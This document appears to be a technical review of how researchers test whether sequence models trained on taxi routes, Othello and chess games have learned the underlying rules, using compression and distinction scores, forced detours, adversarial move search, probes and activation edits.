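Puzzle accuracy is the success rate on puzzles whose statements allow only one arrangement. GPT-4 solved every such puzzle but passed the compression test on only 21% of states. The accompanying text puts every model at or below 40% on compression, but the table gives Qwen 1.5 110B a score of 0.53.

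A state fails if even one verdict differs, so these scores make the models look less consistent than they were on individual statements. If the verdicts on the five statements were independent, GPT-4's 0.21 would correspond to giving the same verdict on a single statement about 73% of the time, and Qwen's 0.53 to about 88%. Answering by coin flip would score 0.03 on compression and 0.25 on distinction recall. Every model beat the coin-flip score on compression, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B did not beat it on distinction recall.

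All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the scores describe that older generation. The scores still show that a model can reliably solve a complete puzzle but give inconsistent answers about incomplete ones.

### Where to put the threshold

Whether a model "allows" a move depends on the threshold. For the random-walk taxi model, Vafa and colleagues tried four values on a smaller sample:

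| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low probability threshold, the model accepts nearly every continuation, so the accepted continuations match after equivalent histories, but different histories are hard to tell apart. With a high threshold, a small drop in probability can make the model reject a continuation it would otherwise accept.

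The researchers conclude that the model is incoherent at every setting, and no row is perfect, but the model looks much closer to the real street map at a threshold of 0.0001 than at the standard 0.01. Another rule, which accepts the most likely moves until their total probability exceeds 0.999, gave 0.73 for compression and 1.00 for both distinction scores. Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc. Their criticism matters for this model, but less for the shortest-path model, whose distinction recall stayed at or below 0.29 at all four thresholds.

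Legal but unattractive moves cause a related problem. A model trained on expert games may give them a probability below the threshold, and the test then counts them as forbidden. A model can therefore have low distinction recall because it predicts how people play, even if it has learned the rules. Compression is less affected, because a shortest route depends only on the current intersection and the destination. Even a model of sensible drivers should make the same predictions after two histories that agree on both.

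One remedy is to train the model to spread probability evenly over all legal moves, so that it no longer favors good moves over bad ones. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess models this way, but the top prediction became much less reliable. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model trained this way on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 91.4% of games, compared with 10.7% for ordinary next-token training. This is probably because, when many legal moves share the probability equally, an illegal move needs only slightly more than each of them to rank first.

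Laufer and Kleinberg's Myhill-Nerode divergence instead compares how much probability the model gives to continuations that the automaton treats differently. A move therefore doesn't switch from allowed to forbidden at a single cut-off, but the tester still has to choose the two tolerances. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) also work with probabilities directly, extending the Myhill-Nerode equivalence from sets of valid strings to the distributions a language model produces.

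### The reply from inside the taxi model

A compression failure shows that the model's predictions differ somewhere after two equivalent histories, but the model may still have represented the current position correctly when both histories ended. Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk model's activations for 146 pairs of histories. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, the activations identified the correct intersection at the end of both histories.

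The researchers argue that the problem arises later, during the continuation. To test this, they took 60 pairs of 12-move histories and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Across all distances, the shared intersection could be identified from the activations after both histories in 419 of 420 cases. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand as the distance to the destination increased, because the model tracked its position less and less accurately on long, unfamiliar rides. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for the correct intersection after every move, the overall score rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

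The scoring rule magnifies this effect. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 moves, and a single disagreement fails the pair. If disagreements were independent, a rate of 0.03% per move would lower the score to 0.50. Real disagreements cluster, so this is only a rough estimate, but it explains how a model can score 1.00 on next steps and 0.50 on compression.

The reply undermines the inference from a low compression score to the absence of a faithful map. The score combines how well the model identifies the present state with how well it keeps track of later ones, so scores from different distances to the destination are not comparable. The claim that the model has recovered the automaton still fails, because recovery requires the right continuations at every length, and about 28% of the continuations in this test left the street network.

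A high compression score can also be misleading. After only 200 training steps, a smaller random-walk model scored 0.404 on compression, although 1.8% of its generated rides stayed on real streets. It treated equivalent histories alike partly because it made the same mistakes after both. A tester can catch a model that is consistent but wrong by also measuring distinction or the rate of legal moves.

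Results can also vary between evaluations of the same method. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reported compression scores of 0.65 for ordinary next-token training and 0.71 for a version that also predicts its own next internal state, both after six passes over the random walks. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original benchmark code on the released models, they got 0.523 and 0.556. The second version still scored higher, but most of the apparent improvement over the original one-pass model disappeared.

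### When the true automaton is missing or too large

Testing distinction requires the complete rules, because the tester has to work out which continuations separate two states. In Manhattan, where each move is in one of eight compass directions, there are 32,768 possible five-move sequences to consider for each pair of states. To test compression, the tester only has to know that two histories lead to the same state, and can often confirm this with a simulator even when nobody has written its rules as an automaton. For language models that reason before answering, the main constraint is the number of queries, which is why Vafa and colleagues left out distinction precision in the seating puzzles.

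Another approach is to extract an automaton from the model and examine it directly. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, do this with an extension of the classic L* algorithm. The algorithm keeps a list of histories that stand for states and a list of test continuations. If a continuation is valid after one history but not after another, the two histories must lead to different states. This in effect applies the Myhill-Nerode theorem to the model's behaviour. The algorithm adds states and continuations until its automaton matches the model on a sample of generated strings.

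They tried it on transformers trained on 11 small languages, whose true automata had 2 to 86 states. For well-trained models of nested brackets, about 100 generated strings were enough to recover nearly all of the correct structure. For imperfect models, comparing the extracted automaton with the true one produced specific strings that the model got wrong. An ordinary check of output would have missed the errors in some of these models, because they had generated only valid strings.

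The method does not yet extend to worlds as large as the Manhattan taxi world, which has about 21 million states. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that their algorithm becomes slow after finding about a thousand states, and that a poorly trained model typically implies an automaton with thousands.

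## Forcing the rollout off its usual path

Testers who cannot work out which continuations distinguish two states can still disturb the model's own rollout. They let the model generate moves, occasionally replace one with a different legal move, and check whether the model's later moves are still legal. This requires only a program that lists the legal moves.

In the corridor, suppose every training walk is RRRRLLLL, to the far end and back, and a model has learned to give R for the first four moves and L for the next four. Left alone, it never makes an illegal move. The tester then replaces its second move with L, which puts the walker back in room 1. The model continues with RR to room 3 and LL to room 1, and then gives a third L, which is illegal. The test shows that the model was counting moves, and that the count matched the room only when none of its moves were replaced.

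### Detours in Manhattan and Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran this test on their taxi models. Each model received a start-destination pair that was not in its training data and generated a ride by always taking its most probable turn. At each turn, a detour replaced the model's choice with a fixed probability. A random detour was a randomly chosen legal turn, and an adversarial detour was the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. After every detour, the destination could still be reached within the 100-step limit. The table gives the share of valid rides at each detour rate.

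| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
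| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The drop at 1% suggests that a single detour nearly always makes the ride fail. Rides in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns, so at a 1% detour rate roughly $0.99^{38} \approx 68\%$ of rides have no detour, and the model completed about that share of its rides (69% and 66%). The same model would very probably have produced a valid ride if the tester had given it the new intersection as a fresh starting point. Its predictions therefore depend on how the taxi reached the intersection, which fits its compression score of 0.10.

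Othello shows the same contrast between kinds of training data. Without detours, both networks that Vafa and colleagues tested played only legal games. When random legal moves replaced 1% of the moves, the network trained on championship games finished 66% of its games legally. When they replaced 10%, it finished 5% legally. The network trained on random games finished at least 96% of its games legally under both kinds of detour, even when detours replaced half of all moves.

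Detours are much less unusual for the models trained on random data, which partly explains their robustness and makes the test less challenging for them. The random-walk taxi model still failed on about half of its rides at the highest rate of adversarial detours. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated that condition on 10,000 pairs of start and destination, the model stopped at the destination on 63.6% of rides, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%.

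A single forced turn did not weaken the model's internal signal for the current intersection any more than a turn the model chose itself. But the lowest-ranked legal turn usually leads away from the destination, so forcing it repeatedly produces long rides that are still far from their goal. States at least 40 moves into a ride with at least 20 moves to go made up 32.3% of states in the detour test, compared with 0.4% in rides like those used for training. For this model, the 75% column therefore measures how well it handles long, unusual rides more than how well it recovers from any one detour.

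### The street map implied by the rides

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's rides imply. They generated 6,400 rides between random pairs of intersections and used an algorithm that keeps every intersection in its true place and follows each ride turn by turn. When the map so far has no street in the required direction, the algorithm adds the real street in that direction. If no such street exists, it invents one to a nearby intersection, choosing the intersection that lets it follow the rest of the ride for longest. In the main version, each intersection can have at most four outgoing streets, no two in the same direction, and no street can be longer than half a mile.

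The map for the random-walk model has streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers. Even with the invented streets, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides (31%). Only about 20% of the rides were invalid, so some valid rides also failed to fit, probably because invented streets had taken the places that real ones needed.

A few wrong turns in 6,400 rides might be enough to spoil a map drawn this way, so the researchers added a control. They took valid rides from the true map, relabelled a turn at random in 20% of them to match the share this model had got wrong, and ran the algorithm again. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't simply have the right map and make occasional transcription errors.

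The control rules out isolated errors, but not a model that has the right map and loses track of its position on it. After a relabelled turn, the rest of the ride still fits the true route, so the algorithm can account for the error by adding one false street. If the model mistakes one corner for another, it produces a series of turns that fit a different part of the map, and the algorithm may need to add several false streets to follow them.

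Beckmann and colleagues favour this second explanation. In 20,000 rides generated under similar conditions, the model reached its destination 81% of the time and left the street network on 8.5% of rides. Of these departures, 57.4% happened at least 60 moves into the ride with at least 20 still to go. States this far from both ends of a ride made up only 5.4% of those in the test and 0.1% of those in ordinary training rides. The random pairs were also a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training distribution. The drawn map therefore fairly represents the model's output on hard rides, but it is poor evidence about what map, if any, the network contains.

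### An adversary that looks for errors

Even an adversarial detour is only an indirect attack. It plays the move that the model considers least likely, which need not be the move most likely to cause a mistake. Balogh and Jelasity search for the mistake itself, using chess. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal next moves after history $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move that the model chooses. Soundness, introduced earlier, then means that

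$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every valid history } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing.$$

This definition concerns the chosen move, so it needs no threshold for what the model "allows". It applies to the model together with its decoding rule, which turns probabilities into a choice. The standard rule here is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token each time. The definition also covers worlds that no finite automaton can describe.

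The adversary plays White and the model plays Black. After history $s$, the adversary plays

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} f(M, sa),$$

where $M$ gives the model's probabilities and $f$ scores each candidate move $a$. Since the maximum runs only over legal moves, the adversary never breaks the rules, and any violation is the model's own. The adversaries differ only in $f$:

- The illegal-move adversary uses $\max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$. It tries each legal move, finds the illegal reply to which the model would give the highest probability, and plays the move for which that probability is greatest.
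- The board-state adversary uses the error of a probe that reads the position from the model's activations.
- The detour adversary uses $-M(a \mid s)$, as in the adversarial taxi detours.
- The random adversary ignores the model and picks any legal move.
- A friendly baseline uses $M(a \mid s)$, so White plays the model's own favourite legal move.

The 24 models combine six sets of games with four ways of training. Three sets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Half the models were trained to predict the next token, and half to spread probability evenly over the legal options. Half of each group were also trained to report the board. All 24 use the GPT-2 design and have 86 million parameters. Each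 adversary played 1,000 games against each model, starting from 10-move openings in that model's training data.

### What broke the chess models

None of the 24 models was sound. The table below covers two that used ordinary next-token training, one on the largest set of random games and the other on the largest set of human games. On unseen games of the kind they had trained on, their top predictions were legal 99.86% and 99.85% of the time, respectively. A game counts as a failure if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

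| Who chooses White's moves | Random-game model | Human-game model |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly baseline | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| The model itself, uncorrected | 26.3% | 42.7% |
| Detour adversary | 51.6% | about 7% |
| Board-state adversary | 54.1% | about 6% |
| Random adversary | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Illegal-move adversary | 97.2% | 38–39% |

The random-game model failed in 97.2% of games under this attack, but it got about 96% of its moves right. Games lasted 51.5 moves on average after the opening, and the model made about 26 of them. Most games ended in one of two rule violations, either a false prediction that the game was over (50.2% of all games) or an illegal move (44.5%).

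The success rate is also too close to 100% to show progress. For the three random-game models with ordinary training, the illegal-move adversary won 99.6%, 99.9% and 97.2% of games as the training set grew. Average game length shows the clear benefit of larger training sets much better, rising from 20.9 to 27.9 and then 51.5 moves over the same range.

The detour adversary was weaker than random play against both models in the table. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that moves with very low probability are essentially random to the model. Surviving adversarial detours in the taxi results is therefore weaker evidence than the name suggests. The board-state adversary was not much better, although it did make the probe's reading of the board worse. This is a first hint that the model's predictions may not depend on what the probe reads.

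### The human-game model and unfamiliar openings

The human-game model seems much more robust, failing in fewer than 40% of games against the illegal-move adversary and in about one in ten against random play. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was staying close to games like those in its training data. Training on human games concentrates probability on a few sensible moves, which leaves little for illegal ones as long as the position is familiar.

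They tested this by starting the games with random legal moves. After 20 random moves (10 by each side), the illegal-move adversary succeeded in 66.7% of games. After 40 it succeeded in 78.5%, and after 60 in 86.4%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the familiar openings were only 10 moves long, so the tests with random moves also started later in the game. But most of the rise had already happened after 20 moves.

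This model's results also look better because its games were shorter. Against random play, they lasted 50.4 moves after the opening, compared with 106.5 for the random-game model. It had learned from people who were trying to win, so it probably checkmated its random opponent before it had many chances to make an error.

Random training data have no clear advantage here, unlike in Manhattan and Othello. Even after 60 random moves, the human-game model failed less often against each of the four adversaries than the random-game model did from its own familiar openings. It failed more often only with the friendly baseline (35.1% compared with 17.2%). This counts against the idea that random data always produce the more accurate implicit world model. It does not show that human games are better for learning the rules, because the human set is larger and its games are shorter.

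### Past the longest training game

Balogh and Jelasity removed all games of more than 150 moves from the training data. Many of the models, especially those trained on large datasets to spread probability over all legal moves, made almost no errors up to move 150 and then suddenly became very unreliable. The researchers infer that these models do not rely on an abstract picture of the board, since a position has the same legal moves whether it arises on move 60 or move 160.

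At least part of the collapse has a simpler explanation. GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each position in a sequence, and the numbers for positions beyond the longest training game are never trained. When the researchers repeated the study with 24 LLaMA-style models, which represent positions by relative distance, some could still predict legal moves after move 150. A bias towards the training length remained, and the LLaMA models were less sound overall. The illegal-move adversary beat the LLaMA version of the human-game model 65.9% of the time.

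The 91.4% failure rate reported earlier for the human-game model trained to spread its probability evenly is probably due more to the length limit than to close competition between legal and illegal moves, the cause suggested earlier. The model's games against random play lasted 131.7 moves on average after a 10-move opening, so most of them came close to the limit or crossed it. Testers should report failures before and after the training length separately, because only failures before it are good evidence of whether the model has learned the rules.

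### How the choice of move affects the result

Since soundness depends on the decoding rule, the researchers repeated the attacks with sampling. The model sampled each token from its four most probable options, in proportion to their probabilities. If fewer than four tokens are legal, at least one of these options breaks the rules, so some increase in failures is unsurprising.

The illegal-move adversary's success rate against the human-game model rose from 38–39% to 65.4%. Against the random-game model it fell only slightly, from 97.2% to 95.8%, even though the adversary still planned as if the model always took its top choice. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the attack finds whole regions where the model is unreliable, rather than isolated positions where the wrong move happens to rank first.

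With sampling instead of greedy decoding, the detour adversary's success against the random-game model rose from 51.6% to 94.4%, well above the 70.3% for random play. The unlikely moves had apparently left the model less certain without often making an illegal move its top choice. Detours were therefore weak only against greedy decoding, the rule that Vafa and colleagues also used in Manhattan.

### What a counterexample proves

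A single counterexample is enough to show that a model is unsound and has not recovered the rules exactly, since a model that had would give illegal moves zero probability. Anyone with a chess program can check the counterexample, and it holds however well the model does on average in other games.

An adversary's failure to find errors doesn't show that the model has none, because the adversary may be searching badly. The illegal-move adversary looks only one move ahead. A variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of using only the largest, raised the success rate against the human-game model from 38–39% to 48.1%. The rates in the table are therefore lower bounds on how often a stronger adversary could force a mistake.

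A counterexample also doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. The adversary can read the model's probabilities and picks moves to make it fail, which few real users do. The table's rows without an adversary are closer to normal conditions, and the results there are still poor. When the human-game model played both sides, it made at least one illegal move in 42.7% of games, even though 99.85% of its next-move predictions on test games were legal.

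That figure also needs careful interpretation, because about 70% of the games in the Lichess set stop early, usually by resignation, and the transcript does not distinguish resignation from checkmate. A model that has learned when players resign will therefore be counted as wrongly ending many games. With the friendly baseline, which corrects White's illegal moves, the model made an illegal move in 3.0% of games and wrongly ended 21.2%. Whether the wrong endings matter depends on what the model is for. This explanation does not apply to the random-game model, because none of its training games ended by resignation or agreement.

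A counterexample also provides little evidence about the cause of an error. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures into seven types. Only two, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate that the model represents the board incorrectly. A model that moves a pinned piece may represent the pinning piece on the wrong square, or may represent the position correctly but misapply the rule. The illegal-move adversary caused more rule-related errors than the other attacks did, so the mix of errors depends partly on the method of attack.

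A model can improve on either its worst-case or its average-case score without improving on the other. The worst case is the better guide for a system that will face hostile users or situations unlike its training data. For routine use, a developer learns more from undisturbed rollouts that start from typical situations. Random detours fall between these two tests and take little compute. Against the random-game model, a game with a random opponent took 0.9 seconds on one processor, while a game with the illegal-move adversary took 28.7 seconds.

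### Valid moves and all the valid moves

Besides being sound, a model that recovers the rules must be complete, meaning that it allows every valid continuation. A chess model that never castled could still be sound, and an adversary of this kind would not detect the missing move, although the distinction test could.

Balogh and Jelasity test only soundness because of a contrast in learning theory. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, compare two tasks. In both, an opponent secretly picks a language (here, any set of strings) from a known list of candidates and presents its members one by one, never showing a non-member. In identification, the learner guesses the language after each example and must always be right after some point. In generation, the learner only has to produce a new member each time, again without error after some point.

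As mentioned earlier, Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identification is impossible in general. An example with integers shows why. Let the candidates be the sets $\{a, a+1, a+2, \dots\}$ for every integer $a$, together with the set of all integers. The opponent lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses $\{0, 1, 2, \dots\}$, which the learner must eventually do because that may be the true set. The opponent then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses $\{-1, 0, 1, \dots\}$, then adds −2, and repeats this forever. The opponent thus lists every integer, so the true set is the set of all integers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

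Generation is easy in the same example. Every candidate set that fits the examples contains all numbers larger than those listed so far, so the learner can always name the next larger one. It never makes an error, but it never produces a number below those it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable list of infinite languages. Their method may produce strings from a smaller and smaller part of the true language, and they describe a tension between validity and breadth. *Language Generation in the Limit* leaves open whether that tension is unavoidable, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the definition itself lets a generator omit valid strings.

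The adversarial chess test most closely resembles an extension of the theorem in which the opponent also supplies the beginning of each string. The positive result still holds if every such beginning has arbitrarily long valid completions in all the candidate languages. But the guarantee applies only after some finite number of examples, and when the opponent supplies the beginnings, no number fixed in advance is always enough, even with just two candidate languages. The theorem is also about a purpose-built algorithm that can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate language, so it guarantees nothing about a transformer trained on 10 million games.

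Gold's result is an obstacle to completeness only when the list of candidates is infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that identification in the limit is always possible when the list is finite. There are only finitely many street maps with 4,580 intersections and eight directions, and finitely many possible sets of chess games up to 150 moves long, so a learner could in principle recover the rules of both worlds exactly. This is difficult in practice because the examples are a tiny share of the valid sequences, and people and shortest-path algorithms almost never produce the legal but pointless moves that would fill in the rest.

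## Whether an internal state drives the predictions

As the chess failures showed, an illegal move alone often doesn't reveal whether a model had the wrong board or misapplied a rule. To find out, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. A probe can show that these numbers contain the state. In an intervention, researchers change the numbers to represent a different state and check whether the predictions change to match.

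Both steps are necessary because a model can store a state without using it. Suppose a corridor network stores the room number but chooses its moves by counting how many it has made, like the model that failed after a forced detour. A probe would read the room number perfectly, but changing the stored number would have no effect on the next move.

### The board inside the Othello network

The network that Li and colleagues trained on random Othello games has eight layers, each of which represents the game so far as 512 numbers. The researchers trained probes to read from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum for each of the three answers and picks the largest, misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. A probe with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7% at the seventh layer. A powerful probe might compute the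 board from traces of the moves instead of reading it from the network, so the researchers also probed an untrained network, where the error never fell below 25%.

Next, they edited the board. They picked one disc, defined a target board $B'$ on which that disc had the other colour, and adjusted the activations $x$ until the probe $p$ reported the target:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

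Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. Later layers receive information from earlier, unedited layers and can restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the model's top $N$ plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. The average also fell from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, which memorised games cannot explain.

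*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network represents the board more simply than the first probes suggested. The network labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. To tell whether a disc is black, a probe would have to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. A linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly with the new labels, compared with at most 75.0% with black and white labels.

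Editing also became simpler. Adding a single fixed direction to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner. This left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02. These results are strong evidence that the network uses its internal board to predict moves.

But the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the top moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe had every square right, and this happened more often towards the end. Editing the board still worked in endgames, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses more than one method at once.

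### A collection of local rules

A 2024 reverse-engineering study of the same network describes many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. The neuron responds regardless of who owns the discs, so this push is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. The rule applies only to these squares, not to similar rows elsewhere.

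Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three layers detect about 75% of them almost perfectly. Others respond to the move number, regardless of the moves played. The analysis does not rule out that the network also contains a single compact method.

These findings are largely compatible with the earlier ones. The edits show that the predictions depend on an internal representation of the board, while the local rules describe how the network computes that representation and derives legal moves from it. A conventional program for checking moves also works through many small comparisons. The difference is that rules learned separately for each square can be right in one corner of the board and wrong in another.

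A network that uses local rules can also do very well on multi-step tests, as this one did when it scored 0.98 on compression and handled most detours. The network trained on championship games did much worse on both. Its board is also harder to read, and even the stronger kind of probe got at least 9.4% of the squares wrong.

### Tracking a state without updating it

A transformer's design makes something like local rules likely. A person following an Othello game updates the board after each of up to 60 moves. An eight-layer transformer has only eight steps to compute the board, and its early layers cannot use a board that a later layer completed for the previous move.

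Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, show how a network can track a state with far fewer layers than moves. They call such a solution a shortcut. The general method is to combine moves before working out any state. Suppose a blocked move in the five-room corridor leaves the walker in place instead of being illegal. Each sequence of moves then has a definite effect on every room:

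| Starting room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After RR | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After LR | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After RRLR | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The network can compute the first two rows at the same time, without knowing where the walker is, and combine them to get the third. Each further layer doubles the number of moves covered, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 moves. Liu and colleagues prove that such a shortcut exists for every finite automaton, although the network has to be wider when there are more states.

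Some worlds need even fewer layers. One layer is enough to tell whether a switch is on or off after any number of flips, because the network can count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd. Two layers are enough for the corridor with blocked moves, however many rooms it has. The network can detect in parallel when the walker was last at an end wall, so it doesn't have to follow the whole walk.

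### What a fixed number of layers cannot track

Keeping track of five objects as they are shuffled is harder. Liu and colleagues show that no transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and reasonable width can do it for arbitrarily long shuffles, unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, and theorists expect them to differ. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and NC¹ contains those that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in NC¹ can be translated into a shuffle of five objects. In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues drew attention to the consequence for language models, which can run into the same limit on tasks such as following a program's variables.

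The limit applies only to sequences that are long enough. Seven rounds of doubling cover 128 moves, so the limit does not explain why the taxi models fail on rides of at most 100 turns. Width may be a more serious obstacle for these models, because the general construction needs a wider network as the number of states grows, and Manhattan has thousands of intersections.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated which method language models actually learn. They trained models to report the order of a set of objects after every shuffle in a sequence. For each of four possible methods, they worked out what a probe for the current order should find in a sequence of $T$ shuffles:

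| Method | What the network computes | Share of orders readable at layer $l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more order per layer | $l/T$ |
| Parallel | Every order within a fixed number of layers | All, from a fixed layer onwards |
| Associative | The combined effect of the last $2^l$ shuffles | $2^l/T$ |
| Parity-associative | First whether the number of swaps is odd or even, then the rest by combining shuffles | $2^l/T$ |

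They also ran a form of intervention called activation patching. They took one sequence, changed its first shuffle to make a second sequence, and ran the model on the second. At a chosen layer, they overwrote the activations for the first part of this sequence with those from the original. The measure of success was

$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{changed}}},$$

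where LD is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the changed answer. A value near 1 means that the patch restored the original answer, so the model must have used something in the overwritten part. In the associative method, information about the first shuffle moves towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double in length from layer to layer, and patching can detect this pattern.

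Li and colleagues found that models of several sizes and designs learned either the associative or the parity-associative method, and found no evidence of step-by-step updating. The method a model learned varied by chance between training runs, though a suitable intermediate training task could steer it. In the parity-associative method, the parity step takes little computation and rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. Models had trouble carrying out the rest of the method reliably, and this sometimes made a large difference on long sequences.

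These results also complicate the use of probes. In the associative method, the middle layers hold the combined effect of recent shuffles, not the order at some earlier time. A tester who probed only these layers for the current order could wrongly conclude that the model was not tracking it.

### Right at short lengths, wrong at longer ones

A corridor network with three layers of doubling can combine at most eight moves. Suppose it always applies the last eight moves to room 1, where every walk starts. It then tracks every walk of up to eight moves correctly. After RRLRLRLR, it places the walker in room 3, which is right. If the next move is L, the walker is really in room 2, but the network leaves out the first R and places the walker in room 1. In the original corridor, where blocked moves are illegal, it would then wrongly rule out another L. Neither next-step tests nor rollouts could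 reveal this fault on walks of up to eight moves.

Trained networks fail in similar ways, though not always for this reason. Liu and colleagues found that transformers readily learn shortcuts for many automata, but that these shortcuts generalise poorly to sequence lengths outside the training data. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (Yang, 2026) reports an example from a world with 121 states and ten actions. The models received a starting state and up to six actions, and had to predict the final state. The medium and large models were more than 99% accurate at those lengths. With seven to twelve actions, their accuracy was between 6.5% and 7.3%, compared with 0.8% for random guessing. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the method ran out of layers or the network had never learned to handle later positions.

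One remedy is to have the model write down intermediate states. It can then read the latest state and apply one more action, so the number of steps it can track no longer depends on the number of layers. Liu and colleagues found that transformers could learn this step-by-step method when training encouraged them to rely on recent entries. A rollout of moves alone doesn't provide these states, because a move such as R doesn't identify the room the walker is in.

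### Illegal moves that the probe's board rules out

Chess provides less support than Othello for the idea that a readable board drives the predictions. In the models that Balogh and Jelasity trained, the same final activations $x$ feed both the board probe and the part of the network that predicts the next token, called the next-token head. For each of these, the researchers computed the gradient of its error with respect to $x$, which is the direction in which a small change raises the error fastest. They then measured the cosine distance between the two directions:

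$$d = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{board}} \cdot g_{\text{token}}}{\lVert g_{\text{board}}\rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{token}}\rVert}.$$

A distance of 0 means the directions are the same, and 1 means they are perpendicular. The averages for the 24 models ranged from 0.966 to 1.000. Even the models trained both to predict moves and to report the board had nearly perpendicular gradients, which may explain why the extra training on the board hardly improved the legality of their moves.

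The second piece of evidence comes from games against the adversary that tries to make the probe misread the board. If the predictions relied on the board that the probe reads, an illegal move should usually be legal on that misread board. This was true of only 14.4% of illegal moves for the model trained on the largest set of random games, and 19.3% for the model trained on human games. Balogh and Jelasity's main text describes these percentages the other way round, but only the table's caption fits their conclusion. The pattern was much weaker in models trained on little data, where the share reached 57.5%.

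Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has a limited causal role in most of their models. They may be right, but they looked only at the last layer, and by then a network may already have used the board to compute its move. The Othello board was easiest to read one layer earlier, and the edits that changed the predictions began in the fourth layer. Unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the gradients show little overlap at the end of the network but are not evidence about earlier layers.

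A model with a correct internal board can also make an illegal move because it misapplies a rule, as in the earlier example of the pinned piece. Editing the board in the middle layers, as in the Othello experiments, would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that doesn't use its board should make the same move after the edit. The chess results do show that an accurate probe does not guarantee legal play.

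### Do actions have reusable counterparts inside the model?

For each action, a model that tracks a state might have an internal operation that turns the activations before the action into those after it. If so, it should be possible to chain these operations. Yang looked for them in Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 36 layers. The prompts described containers that were empty or filled with one of four colours, and actions that emptied or refilled them.

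At layer 28, a probe read the state of a container correctly 82.9% of the time, compared with 20.8% for a control with random labels. Changing the state at layers 28 and 36 shifted the model's answers as intended, while changes at layers 4 and 16 had no detectable effect.

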